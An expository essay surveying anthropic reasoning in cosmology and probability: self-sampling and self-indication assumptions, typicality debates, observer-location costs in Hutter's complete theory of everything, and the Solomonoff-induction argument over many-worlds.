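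SSA without SIA also has an awkward consequence, the doomsday argument. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. A random human is more likely to be born that early if a few hundred billion people ever live than if hundreds of trillions do, so SSA raises the probability of early extinction. SIA cancels this effect because it favours the longer future by the same factor.

In his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom looked for a way to keep SSA without SIA. The chapter *Observation Selection Theory* applies SSA to observer-moments and considers an incubator that tosses a fair coin. Heads produces one observer with a black beard and one with a white beard, while tails produces only the black-bearded one. Each observer spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. Moments in which an observer knows their beard is black make up a quarter of all observer-moments after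 heads and half after tails. An observer who sees a black beard should therefore assign heads a probability of 1/3.

Bostrom avoids this shift by putting the observer-moment that knows its beard is black into a reference class of its own. Its observation is then certain whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at one-half. But a class containing only those who see D makes D certain on every theory, so the problem of freak observers returns. Neal points out that the class must be at least somewhat larger than the set of observers with your exact memories. Bostrom therefore needs a reason to use narrow classes for the incubator and wider ones for cosmology.

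### White's objection about this universe

Arguments for a multiverse often start from fine-tuning, the claim that life would have been impossible if the physical constants had been slightly different. If there are many universes with different constants, it is unsurprising that some of them allow life. The philosopher Roger White objected that the evidence to explain is that this universe allows life, not just that some universe does. He argued that the existence of other universes doesn't make it more probable that this one allows life.

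Suppose each universe has one chance in a thousand of allowing life. With 10,000 universes, at least one almost certainly does, so "some universe allows life" favours the multiverse over a single universe by about 1,000 to 1. But "this universe allows life" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under both hypotheses, so it favours neither. Ian Hacking had compared some arguments of this kind to the mistake of a gambler who walks in, sees a double six and concludes there must have been many earlier rolls.

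Bostrom considers the objection as it applies to planets. He imagines that we could ask every intelligent species, by telepathy, whether life evolved on its planet. They would all say yes, however rare life is, because there is no one on a lifeless planet to call it "this planet". So we can't learn anything from their answers about how easily life evolves, provided that it was likely to evolve somewhere. For universes, the reply is that anyone who says "this universe" must be in one that allows life. The remaining evidence is that someone exists to say it, which the multiverse makes more probable.

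The reply seems to assume that I could have been one of the speakers in a different universe. A defender of White can deny this and say that if this universe had been barren, I would not have existed, even if there were life elsewhere. The two sides can agree about what exists under each hypothesis and still disagree about whether the other universes gave me more chances to exist.

### Neal's evidence without "I"

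Neal considers SSA and SIA ad hoc and replaces both with full non-indexical conditioning. Indexical information is what words such as "I" and "now" express. His method leaves it out but uses everything else you know, including every trivial memory, so the evidence is that someone with exactly your memories exists.

He illustrates the method with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely in advance. Every subject flips a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If your evidence is only that some subject got this sequence, the probability of a single subject falls to 0.0093 and the probability of 20 subjects rises to 0.069. If your evidence is that you were a subject and got it, the probability of n subjects is n/210, or 0.0048 for a single subject and 0.0952 for 20.

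Neal gets the second result without using "I". There is some tiny chance ε that a given subject has your age, hair colour, taste in music and other memories. With n subjects, the chance that someone has them all and also flips your sequence is almost exactly nε/8, which is proportional to n. The same calculation addresses the problem of freak observers, because someone with all your memories, including the memory of a particular reading, is much more likely to exist if that reading is correct.

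As long as duplicates are improbable, the method gives the same results as SSA and SIA together, including the preference for theories with more observers. Neal defends this preference when the theories agree on the size of the universe. His example is L. S. Marochnik's 1983 theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. If the region contains 5% of the possible sites, SIA lowers the odds on the theory from even to 1 to 20. Finding that the Sun is in the region then multiplies the odds by 20, which makes them even again. SSA alone leaves the odds even initially, so the same finding raises them to 20 to 1 in favour of the theory.

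To decide between these answers, Neal imagines beings who live in the atmospheres of all stars, including ours. For them, finding humans around the Sun counts against Marochnik's theory by a factor of 20, and finding that the Sun is in the special region counts for it by the same factor, so they end at even odds. Similarly, someone who finds a fish in an acidic lake hasn't learned whether its species lives only in acidic lakes. A supporter of SSA can make humans and star-beings agree by putting them in the same reference class, but their conclusion then depends on how many star-beings there are, which seems irrelevant to where planets form.

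The method breaks down once duplicates are certain. If N observers each have a chance ε of having your memories, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. This is close to Nε while Nε is small, but it approaches one as N grows. Every sufficiently large universe then predicts your memories equally well.

Neal calculates how large that is. If each of a brain's 10^11 neurons stores one bit, there are about 10^(30 billion) possible sets of memories. Even on generous assumptions, the observable universe has room for only about 10^42 observers. But theories of cosmic inflation, an early burst of rapid expansion, usually imply an infinite universe in which each possible observer exists infinitely many times. Neal admits that his method no longer solves the problem of freak observers in such a universe. He suggests ignoring infinity for now, because he doubts that very remote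 regions can matter to local questions.

In terms of the universal prior, Neal's evidence is that a string occurs somewhere. For n bits of memory, this evidence stops distinguishing between hypotheses once there are around 2^n observers. At that number, a locator is also about as long as the memories.

### Hartle and Srednicki against typicality

The physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007) accepted the conclusion that Bostrom and Neal had tried to avoid. In *Are We Typical?*, they argue that all we know is that our data exist at least once, and that the number of other observers and what they see are irrelevant to testing a theory.

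Hartle and Srednicki consider a theory that predicts intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter, far more numerous than humans. It would be absurd to reject this theory merely because it makes humans atypical of the solar system. Yet SSA penalises it. With H humans and J jovians, SSA multiplies the probability of our data by H/(H + J), the chance that a randomly chosen being is human. Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy, because nobody made a random choice. We did not first exist as disembodied entities and then become human. They add that nobody would square the factor just because both of them are human.

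In their model universe, each cycle of time is either red or blue and has some chance of containing an observer. One theory makes all the cycles red and the other makes only some of them red. We see red. The probability that at least one observer sees red is

1 − (1 − p)^R,

where p is the chance of an observer in each cycle and R is the number of red cycles. Take 1,000 cycles, with 100 of them red on the second theory. If p is one in 100,000, the probabilities are about 1% and 0.1%, and our observation favours the all-red theory by 10 to 1. If p is one in ten, both probabilities exceed 99.99%, and seeing red tells us almost nothing.

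In *Typicality Defended* (2007), the cosmologist Don Page objected that this discards the first-person part of the evidence. Suppose one region contains an observer who sees D1, and 999 others contain observers who see D2. Both are certain to be seen by someone, so their probabilities of being seen add up to two, as with the program that prints all strings. Page requires the probabilities that a theory assigns to all possible observations to add up to one. If the regions have equal weight, the probabilities of seeing D1 and D2 are 0.001 and 0.999.

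Page agrees that there was no physical selection. He compares the calculation with how believers in many worlds predict an experiment's result. They calculate as if the wave function collapsed to one branch, although they think it never does. He also argues that existence probabilities unfairly favor vast multiverse theories, which don't explain anything because they predict everything.

Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, raise a similar objection, using laboratories as the example. If the evidence is only that some laboratory got a result, building a second laboratory makes the experiments in both less conclusive, because it gives a misleading result another chance to occur. They grant that we have no direct evidence that we are typical, but they take the success of science so far as a reason to assume that we are.

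### A distribution over copies

The jovian example still has some force, because a theory can hardly be wrong just for predicting neighbours. But Page is right that a prediction needs probabilities for what we will see. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, make room for both points. They distinguish third-person probabilities, which concern what the universe contains, from first-person probabilities, which concern what we observe. A theory T supplies only the first kind. To get the second, they add a xerographic distribution ξ, which gives the probability that we are each of the copies with our data:

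P(we see q) = the sum, over all copies A, of ξ(A) × P(copy A sees q).

Observation then tests T and ξ together. Srednicki and Hartle allow several choices of ξ, including some that make us atypical. In the red and blue universe, treating us as a random member of all the observers favours the all-red theory by 10 to 1, whatever p is. Treating us as a random member of only those who see red doesn't help, because it gives the same likelihoods as asking whether anyone sees red. This choice resembles Bostrom's move of giving an observation its own reference class.

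They apply this to Boltzmann brains, the freak observers that random fluctuations produce. In one model, the universe expands forever after a Big Bang, and infinitely many such brains appear, some with exactly our data. If we are typical of the copies, we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains, and what we see next should be disorder. If ξ is concentrated on copies close enough to a Big Bang, we are ordinary observers and can make the usual predictions. Srednicki and Hartle admit that we don't know we aren't Boltzmann brains. They prefer the second ξ because it yields predictions that observation can confirm. (Müller later approached these brains by starting from the observer instead of the world.)

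The fact that ξ makes science possible is a weak reason to believe that it is true. In the universal prior, the locator partly fills the role of ξ, because copies that take more bits to find get less weight. This at least fixes the distribution before anyone considers whether its consequences are convenient, though it makes the answer depend on the choice of machine.

Two later works treat typicality as an assumption that evidence can overturn. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) compares combinations of theories and xerographic distributions and finds that assuming typicality does not always give the data the highest probability. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) defends a limited use of the assumption. It argues that anyone who repeats a measurement has to assume the results are typical of the phenomenon, and that the success of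 the inquiry justifies this assumption, though it could still be false. It treats the better-motivated typicality assumptions in cosmology the same way, as rules for conducting inquiry. This argument supports trusting a series of measurements more clearly than it supports treating ourselves as a random draw from all intelligent beings.

### Page's problem with the Born rule

The Born rule turns a quantum state into probabilities, but Page (2010) proves in *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe* that it doesn't supply the missing distribution when an observer has copies. The usual form of the rule calculates the probability of an outcome with a projection operator, which represents a yes-or-no question about the state. If the answer to such a question can be yes, then it is certain to be yes in some state.

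Page considers two identical observers, at places A and B, who each see either 1 or 2. He takes states that combine only two possibilities. In one, the observer at A sees 1 and the observer at B sees 2, and in the other, the results are reversed. Exactly one of them sees 1 in either case, so an observer who might be at either place should give seeing 1 a probability strictly between zero and one in every such state. But any projection operator suitable for the outcome 1 gives it a probability of one in some of these states. So no projection operator can represent "I see 1".

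Page lists three possible replacements. Suppose the quantum state gives equal weight to a small universe and a large one. The small universe has one location, where an observer sees 1. The large universe has 90 locations, nine of which contain an observer who sees 2.

| Rule | What determines an observation's probability | Relative weights of 1 and 2 | Probability of seeing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume weighting | Expected number of times it occurs | 1 to 9 | 10% |
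| Volume averaging | Expected fraction of locations where it occurs | 1 to 0.1 | 91% |
| Observational averaging | Expected fraction of all observations | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Volume weighting treats the two parts of the quantum state as SIA treats two theories, and observational averaging treats them as SSA does. Nothing in the state favours one rule over another, as Page (2008) also concluded in *Insufficiency of the Quantum State for Deducing Observational Probabilities*. He guessed that volume averaging would fit our observations best, and suspected that volume weighting gives too much probability to Boltzmann brains.

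Srednicki and Hartle reply that the Born rule remains correct for third-person probabilities and that only first-person ones need an addition. Both sides agree that the quantum state is not enough, so they mostly disagree about what to call the addition. Cooperman (2010), in *Rescuing the Born Rule for Quantum Cosmology*, shows that the rule does give Page's probabilities if generalised measurements are allowed as well as projection operators. But someone still has to choose the measurement, and that choice sets the weight of each copy.

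Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that every probability anyone has used successfully comes from quantum fluctuations. Colliding water molecules become unpredictable for quantum reasons almost at once, and billiard balls after about eight collisions. In a coin toss, random motion of molecules in the nerves shifts the timing by about a millisecond, enough to change the number of turns by half a turn. The probability that I am copy A of an observer rather than copy B has no such source. Rather than add one, they say that a theory doesn't answer questions that require such a probability. This is a problem because, in a universe with enough copies, those questions include what we will see in the next experiment.

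### Weighting observers by their branches

In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2015) propose a rule that applies to copies of an observer in different branches as well as within one branch. On their account, a measurement splits the observer before she knows the result. Decoherence separates the branches in less than 10^−20 seconds, whereas a thought takes tens of milliseconds. For a moment, several copies of her are in identical states, and each can wonder which branch she is in.

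Counting branches, the simplest way to answer, gives odd results. Suppose Alice's device measures a particle's spin, and a second device measures another particle only if the first result is up. There are two branches after the first measurement and three after the second, so counting lowers Alice's probability for down from one-half to one-third, although nothing has changed in her or her own detector. Sebens and Carroll conclude that her probabilities should depend only on the state of herself and her detector.

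They derive the Born rule from this principle. Suppose up and down have equal amplitudes, and a second display shows a heart for up and a diamond for down. Rewiring the second display so that the heart goes with down does not affect the first display, so the probability of down stays the same. It also leaves the state of Alice and the second display unchanged, so the probability of a heart stays the same. Since the heart appears with up before the change and with down after it, up and down must be equally probable. For probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, they split the larger branch into two equal branches and apply the same argument to all three.

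The general rule gives each observer i the weight of the branch that contains her, which is the squared size of the branch's amplitude a(i):

P(I am observer i) = |a(i)|² / (the sum of |a(j)|² over all observers j in the same situation).

This rule matches the Born rule when each branch has one observer, and it treats observers in the same branch as equally probable. In one example, Beauty goes to sleep before a spin measurement with equal amplitudes for up and down. If the result is up, she wakes on Monday, loses her memory of the day and wakes again on Tuesday. If it is down, she wakes only on Monday. The three awakenings have equal weight, so on waking she should assign a probability of two-thirds to up.

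The rule also answers Page by supplying the weights of the copies. If the ten observers in the earlier example are in identical states until they look, it gives a 10% probability of seeing 1, the same as volume weighting. It therefore favours branches with many copies, but it applies within one given universe and doesn't say whether a theory with more observers is more probable. (Later writers reached results like SIA's by counting programs.)

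Sebens and Carroll call their derivation provisional. Their principle ignores extra copies of Alice that arise when a distant measurement splits her branch, but counts extra copies elsewhere in the same branch. They acknowledge that the splitting could turn out to be relevant. The rule also doesn't always give an answer when there are infinitely many observers. If the number of observers in a branch grows as e^(ωt) and the branch's amplitude shrinks as e^(−γt), the observers' total weight is finite only if γ > ω/2. Otherwise, the rule gives no probability.

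## 2009 to 2010: counting the observer's location in the length of a theory

Page, Srednicki and Hartle looked for a rule that divides probability among an observer's copies. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, instead counted the bits needed to locate the observer and added them to the length of the theory. Hutter treats a theory of everything as a program that generates the whole history of a universe or multiverse. He argues that such a theory can be perfectly accurate and still be useless, because an observer who doesn't know where she is in that history can't predict anything.

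### From the geocentric model to the list of all numbers

Hutter arranges theories roughly by the size of the world they describe. The geocentric model puts humanity at the centre, and the heliocentric model moves it to one of eight planets. Modern cosmology adds some 10^22 stars, and inflation theory implies that the whole universe is vastly larger than the visible part. Multiverse theories add further universes with different properties, and Schmidhuber's program computes every computable one. The next theory is an infinite series of coin flips, which contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite.

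The last theory needs no coins. Much like the short program that prints every string, it writes out the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on as one long string, 11011100101…. Hutter calls this the "All-a-Carte" model, and it describes every possible universe that has a finite record.

Each time a theory enlarges the world, it raises a new question about the observer's place in it. A small child who thinks she is the centre of the world has no reason to ask why she is this person, and a believer in the geocentric model has no reason to ask why we live on this planet. Astronomers accepted such questions because the larger theories eventually predicted more. Beyond some point, larger theories stop improving predictions. For example, the physicist Lee Smolin suggested that every black hole produces a new universe with different properties. This explains why a universe like ours exists,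 but it predicts little about ours until someone specifies which one it is.

With the list of all numbers, the whole task is to specify the observer's place in it. An observer who knew she was in the middle of the pattern 001011011 could predict 0010 on her left and 1011 on her right, but to know that she was there, she would already have to know the pattern.

### The pair (q, s)

Hutter therefore splits a theory into two programs. The first, q, generates the universe as a string u, which he compares to a high-resolution 3D film running from the big bang to the end. The second, s, reads u and extracts the observations o. If the observer is a video camera, s contains its position, the direction it points in and what it can register. Hutter calls the pair (q, s) a complete theory of everything. The rule for choosing between pairs is:

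Among the pairs whose output o begins with the observed history, choose the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s).

The chosen pair then predicts future observations by continuing to run. If the rule left out Length(s), the list of all numbers would beat any serious theory. If it left out Length(q), the universe program could store the observed history, and s would only have to copy it.

No existing theory reproduces an observer's data exactly, so Hutter adds a table b that corrects the errors and fills the gaps, and minimises Length(q) + Length(b) + Length(s). He applies this to the astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric model describes positions in the sky more or less directly, so its s is simple. The heliocentric model needs a longer s because it converts orbits around the Sun into what someone on Earth sees. If both models were perfect, the heliocentric one would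 have the shorter total only if its q were shorter by more than the length of this conversion. Hutter notes that Copernicus's model did not initially predict better than its rival but was much simpler. Kepler's refinements made it more accurate, which shortened the table of errors.

### What it costs to find one person

To estimate the length of the address, Hutter assumes a visible universe of 10^11 galaxies with 10^11 stars each. Most stars last a few billion years, so perhaps three times as many have existed since the big bang. If s lists them in the order they formed, specifying the Sun's place in the list takes about 75 bits. Picking the Earth out of eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one person out of seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits.

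He also guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity might take ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. The address adds less than 1% even to the shorter program.

The address stays short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of places. A universe a million times larger adds 20 bits. These bits are counted only once, whereas a theory that predicts better saves bits on every new observation. If the heliocentric model saved a single bit per entry in the tables of 1600, a few thousand entries would save far more than the 3 bits needed to specify the Earth. A large universe is therefore acceptable if its laws are simpler or more accurate than those of a small one.

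In the list of all numbers or all strings, an address is about as long as the entry it locates, so the locator has to contain a snapshot of the whole universe. The shortest universe program in Hutter's collection is therefore part of the longest complete theory.

The 111-bit estimate leaves out much of what s must do. Sorting stars by age requires a routine that recognises stars in raw physical data. Other routines have to recognise planets and people, and read the signals in one person's nerves. Hutter's formal definition includes the observer's powers of perception in s, but this estimate omits them. These routines could easily be longer than the address, and they raise the same difficulty as Finney's untested program for translating brains into experiences. But two theories with the same physics would need the same routines, so the omission doesn't weaken Hutter's case that a universe's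 size adds little to the length of a theory.

### Every computable universe plus an address

Hutter regards the theory that every computable universe exists as the critical point between sane and insane theories. Its program interleaves the output of all programs into one string. Suppose that physicists find a good ordinary theory (q, s). A believer in all computable universes can reproduce its predictions with a locator made of three pieces: a routine r that pulls the bits of a single universe out of the interleaved string, the program q to identify that universe, and the old s. The total length is

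Length(program for all universes) + Length(r) + Length(q) + Length(s).

The first two terms don't depend on what the physicists found, so the universal theory is longer than the best ordinary theory by a fixed number of bits. The universal theory also doesn't save any work, since finding our universe among all the others requires finding its laws.

| Theory | Universe program q | What the locator s contains |
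|---|---|---|
| Standard model plus gravity | Perhaps 16,000 bits | The observer's address and powers of perception |
| All computable universes | Short | The laws of our universe, then the observer's address and powers of perception |
| All binary numbers | Shortest | A snapshot of the whole universe |

A fixed number of bits may be small next to 16,000, but 100 extra bits divide a theory's weight by 2^100. That would be overwhelming evidence against the other universes if the number of extra bits didn't depend on the choice of universal machine. On a machine that runs all programs by default and needs a long instruction to run just one, the universal theory would be shorter. Hutter's rule clearly disfavors the list of all numbers, whose penalty grows with the amount of data it has to locate, but the rule can't settle whether the other computable universes exist.

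In *Observer localization in multiverse theories*, a paper from a February 2010 conference, Hutter (2011) claimed that including the observer's location is both necessary and sufficient to keep a theory of everything from becoming a "theory of nothing". Including it is sufficient for the list of all numbers. But "necessary" is too strong if it means that a theory must include a locator whose length counts against it, because Srednicki and Hartle's xerographic distribution also yields predictions in a world full of copies of the observer, without using program lengths. A theory does need some link between the world it describes and the observer's data.

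### Noise and the digits of π

So far, q has generated one definite history. Quantum theory gives only probabilities, so Hutter also defines a probabilistic pair. Q gives each universe u a probability, and S gives the probability of observing o in u. Together they predict o with probability

P(o) = the sum of S(o|u) × Q(u) over all universes u.

A code designed for these probabilities can record the actual observations in about |log2 P(observations)| bits, so the quantity to minimise becomes

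Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log2 P(observations)|.

The third term replaces the table of errors. It is zero if the theory predicted the data with certainty, and it grows as the data become more surprising.

Hutter's example is a string that begins 110010010000. One theory treats it as a series of fair coin flips, which takes very little code but makes the third term one bit for every bit observed. The other treats it as π in binary, which takes a longer program but makes the third term zero. If the program for π is 200 bits longer, the coin-flip theory has the shorter total length for strings under 200 bits, and the π theory has the shorter total for strings over 200 bits. After 1,000 bits, the π theory's total is 800 bits shorter. The observer sees the whole string in this example, so location adds no bits to either total.

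The same accounting covers the constants of nature, which need only finite precision even if their exact values have infinitely many digits. If a theory depends smoothly on a constant, n observations require specifying that constant only to within about 1/√n, which takes roughly ½ log2 n bits. With a million observations, each of the standard model's 20 or so constants would take about 10 bits.

In real physics, the third term is enormous, because every chance event that affects the data adds to it. Two theories that give the data the same probability share this term, so it cancels when we compare them. It matters if one theory replaces the chance events with something shorter, and Hutter agrees with Schmidhuber that finding a pseudorandom generator behind quantum noise would be a real improvement. (Later writers disagreed over how to apply such a formula to quantum branches.)

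### Occam's razor from random programs

The rule so far relies on Occam's razor, which Hutter also tries to prove. He assumes that every computable universe exists and that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program of up to L bits. He calls this universal self-sampling. It doesn't favour short programs, since about half of these programs have exactly L bits.

Now keep only the programs whose output begins with the observed history, and let the shortest of them have l bits. Adding bits that the machine never reads doesn't change what a program prints, so this program has about 2^(L−l) padded versions. A theorem of algorithmic information theory implies that the total number of matching programs isn't much larger, because if there were many more long ones, there would also have to be a shorter one. The same count applies to any particular continuation of the history. If the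 shortest program for the history plus that continuation has l′ bits, then

P(continuation, given the history) ≈ 2^(L−l′) / 2^(L−l) = 2^−(l′−l).

Suppose that L is 100 and the shortest program for the history has 40 bits. About 2^60 programs print the same continuation as this one. About 2^50 print a continuation that requires a 50-bit program, so that continuation is about a thousand times less probable, whatever the value of L. Hutter concludes that we are most likely in a universe equivalent to the simplest one that fits our observations.

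He says that the result isn't new and that his aim was an elementary proof. As L increases, the probabilities approach the universal prior. The approximations hide the difference between the shortest program and the sum over all programs. The preference for simplicity comes from the padding, since a short program leaves more room for unread bits. This preference therefore depends on the choice to sample programs instead of histories.

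Uniform sampling of programs isn't special either. Sterkenburg points out that we get the same class of universal priors if we replace the fair coin with any other computable source of input, provided that no single infinite input has positive probability. Suppose the coin comes up 0 nine times out of ten. A program of 20 zeros then has a probability of about 12%, while a program of five ones has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so a shorter program is no longer always more probable, as it is with a fair coin. Hutter argues that universal self-sampling would seem a reasonable place to start if we knew only that the universe is computable. That is plausible, but the proof then leaves us to explain why programs are equally probable instead of why simple theories are more probable.

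The proof assumes the universal theory, although the selection rule ranks it slightly below the best ordinary theory. Hutter considers the universal theory a safer bet because any more specific theory could fail tomorrow. The assumption is compatible with the ranking because the proof concerns which universe we are in, and the rule would select the same laws whether or not the other universes exist.

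### Is the world computable?

If our universe is computable, the universal theory contains it, and no observation can refute that theory. But the risk of being wrong then lies in the assumption of computability. Sterkenburg regards this as a substantive assumption about the data, which is hard to evaluate and commits its defenders to something like the thesis that nature is computable.

Hutter answers the worry that space may be continuous by describing a universe of tiny particles in a continuous space. He lists all points with rational coordinates and writes 1 if a particle occupies the point and 0 if not. The resulting string describes the universe exactly. This shows that a continuous universe can be encoded as an infinite string, but not that a finite program can print that string. Most infinite strings have no such program. The razor needs only a weaker assumption, because an observer's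 data are always finite and every finite string has a program.

### One string of observations

Hutter also assumes that an observer's whole experience is a single string that grows with time. This is true of a robot with a camera. For a human, he suggests using the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves as the string. People forget most of what they see, so he proposes either recording the signals or allowing for uncertain memories. He thinks this requires only one philosophical commitment, that we can tell whether two finite strings are the same.

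The string includes everything the observer has ever learned. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that putting all prior scientific knowledge at the start of the data makes the choice of machine mostly harmless for predictions. That knowledge doesn't help to choose between an ordinary theory and the universal theory, because their predictions are identical.

Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, objects that sensory signals aren't the whole of experience. Damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signals from her eyes stay the same. He therefore replaces the sensory string with a sequence of whole-brain states, which he calls mind-states. He also emphasises that s is more than a coordinate, because extracting a mind-state from a description of particles may take any amount of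 computation.

In Leuenberger's version, an observer knows her present mind-state but not its position in the sequence. He puts a universal prior on the position, so positions with short descriptions are more probable. A program for the sequence and a program for the position can be combined into one that prints only the present mind-state. Summing over all such pairs gives a mind-state the same probability, up to a constant factor, as summing over the programs that print it alone. This is Finney's measure for observer-moments, derived from Hutter's starting point. Hutter's growing string and Finney's separate moments are therefore more similar than they seem, though a constant factor can still change a prediction.

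### Is the observer's place random?

Hutter says that our location within the universe is random too, but in the proof he sets s to the identity, which means that the observer sees the whole universe. He therefore derives a razor for Length(q) alone, without the penalty for location that is the paper's main novelty.

Sampling q and s together as random programs extends the argument. The same count of padded versions then favours the smallest Length(q) + Length(s). But this assumes that random programs pick out observers as well as universes, so a place with a short address counts for more than one with a long address. A more familiar way to choose a random location gives each of N places a probability of 1/N. As with UDASSA, the two methods usually agree closely in a finite universe, but only random programs give an answer in an infinite one.

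*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* illustrates the role of the address with Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. A book has a short address only if it is in a special place, for example if *Hamlet* is on an altar. Hutter's rule would likewise favour a universe in which our history was easy to find over one in which it was hard to find. Someone who thinks all places are equally real may see no reason for this preference, and the razor for universes doesn't provide one.

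The method removes one difficulty with the self-sampling assumption, the need to define a reference class of observers. Hutter samples from all places, living or dead, and the requirement that s reproduce the observed history excludes the dead ones.

Counting the observer's location also changes the problem of Boltzmann brains. Citing Hutter, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues that observers with a universal prior will consider themselves ordinary even if they know that the universe is full of such brains, so cosmologists have no reason to reject a theory for predicting them. This is because a brain that arose by chance has an address about as long as its memories, while an ordinary observer with the same memories has a shorter one, since s can use the orderly history that produced her. The argument requires the theory to contain ordinary observers.

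## 2008 to 2012: whether a many-worlds hypothesis must name the branch

Hutter estimated that one person's address in the visible universe takes about 111 bits, however much that person goes on to observe. But the address of a quantum branch gets longer with every measurement. Finney worried in 2005 that these extra bits would leave a many-worlds universe with almost no weight. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued that the number of worlds doesn't count against a theory. Much of the dispute that followed took place on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded in 2009.

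### Counting laws instead of worlds

In *Decoherence is Simple*, Yudkowsky answers the common complaint that many-worlds breaks Occam's razor by adding a vast number of unseen worlds. He replies that Solomonoff induction counts the bits in a program's code and ignores the memory it uses while running. A gram of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10^23 atoms, and chemists needed only a moderate amount of evidence to believe this, because the same laws cover every atom. A theory with a separate law for each atom would need vastly more evidence.

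Yudkowsky bases this on the rule that adding a detail to a claim can't make it more probable. A story with ten yes-or-no details shares the available probability with 1,023 equally detailed alternatives. Memory use isn't such a detail, because it doesn't exclude any alternatives. He also notes that people once wrongly used Occam's razor to argue against the idea that nebulae are distant galaxies, because it added so many stars. Favoring hypotheses with fewer objects would also imply that a spaceship vanishes once cosmic expansion has carried it out of reach of any signal, because a model without the ship has fewer parts and predicts the same observations.

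Yudkowsky thinks objects do count toward a theory's complexity if the theory has to specify them. When a thermometer reads 22 °C, the air molecules in the room could be in any of an enormous number of states. Almost all of them give the same reading, so the explanation doesn't have to pick one. But someone who explains a billiards shot by ten collisions between ten particular balls needs every ball to be in the right place, so an explanation with five collisions is better. He thinks many-worlds resembles the thermometer case, because the Schrödinger equation generates the worlds and nobody has to list them.

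In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets and says that "I will win" is simpler than "someone will win", since it mentions only one ticket. Yudkowsky considers this absurd. The difficulty appears if Fred Smith then wins ten draws in a row. "Someone wins each draw" is still certain, but recording the winners takes about 20 bits per draw, or 200 bits in all. A theory on which the same person always wins needs only 20 bits for Fred's name, plus a description of how the lottery is fixed. Once the data include the winner's name, a theory has to account for it. An observer's measurement results are data of this kind, because they come from one branch.

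### The output has to begin with the record

Critics pointed out that M counts a program only if its output begins with the observed history. If an observer measures 100 quantum coin flips, each with equal amplitudes for 0 and 1, a program that solves the Schrödinger equation and prints every branch will print about 10^30 records. If it prints them in numerical order, its output begins with a hundred 0s, so it contributes to M only for an observer who saw a hundred 0s. Interleaving the records doesn't help, because someone then has to pick out the bits that belong to one branch, which takes information that the program's length doesn't include.

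Adding a locator for one branch to a many-worlds program gives it the right output, so some of these critics went too far in concluding that Solomonoff induction never considers many-worlds. Here the locator takes 100 bits, one for each flip.

Defenders of many-worlds replied that a theory with random collapses needs the same 100 bits, which also answers Finney's worry. If each measurement leaves only one outcome, and chance decides which, the laws don't determine the record, so the program has to contain it. If the laws take 1,000 bits, the program for the collapse theory takes about 1,100.

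| Hypothesis | What the program contains | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Many-worlds, printing every branch | Laws | 1,000, but the output begins with the wrong record |
| Many-worlds, printing one branch | Laws and a locator for the branch | About 1,100 |
| Collapse, with random outcomes | Laws and the outcomes | About 1,100 |

Hutter's formula gives the same total, because a record with probability 2^−100 adds 100 bits to the length of the theory. On a monotone machine, the two 1,100-bit programs might even be identical. The machine reads the laws from its input tape, then reads 100 more bits and prints what follows from them. Physicists can interpret those bits as describing either how chance turned out or which branch the observer is in.

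### The bits that don't cancel

In the table, "about" covers the instructions that each program needs besides the laws and the 100 bits. Defenders of many-worlds argued that a collapse program needs more of these instructions. Both programs have to compute the wave function and find the observers in it, but a collapse program also has to determine when a collapse happens, delete the other outcomes and rescale what is left. They compared this to a program that follows one observer through a large universe and deletes every photon that will never come back to her, which makes the program longer even though it leaves a smaller universe.

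The critics answered that a many-worlds program must do much the same to print one observer's data. It has to discard the results she didn't see and rescale the probabilities of the rest, or its later predictions will be wrong. They also objected to the choice of rival theory, because only objective collapse theories, which treat collapse as a physical event, have to specify when it happens. The Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional reading of quantum mechanics, needn't regard the wave function as a physical thing, so it may not provide a simulation of the world to compare.

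They also disagreed about decoherence. Defenders said the separation of branches follows from the laws and a suitable early state, much as the growth of entropy does, so the program needs no extra code for it. Critics said nobody had finished deriving the separation.

A difference of 20 bits in these instructions would give one theory a million times the weight of the other. But nobody has written either program, and the choice of universal machine could produce a difference that small. Yudkowsky is right that the number of worlds adds nothing to a theory's length, but his argument doesn't establish that many-worlds is the shorter theory once both programs have to print what somebody saw.

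### Unequal outcomes and the length of a branch label

In his essay, Yudkowsky also mentions a question he doesn't answer. If different versions of us see both outcomes of a measurement, why doesn't every measurement with two possible outcomes look like a fair coin flip?

Suppose that the Born rule gives the outcomes of a measurement probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that an observer makes 100 such measurements and gets 90 common results and 10 rare ones. Each measurement creates two branches, so a program can label them 0 and 1 and locate her record in 100 bits. But it can also give short labels to branches with large amplitudes. The program treats its input as a binary number between 0 and 1. It assigns the first nine-tenths of that range to the common outcome and the last tenth to the rare one, and divides the chosen part in the same way at the next measurement. After 100 measurements,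 her record has a range of width

0.9^90 × 0.1^10 ≈ 7.6 × 10^−15,

and picking out a number in that range takes

90 × log2(1/0.9) + 10 × log2(1/0.1) ≈ 13.7 + 33.2 ≈ 47 bits.

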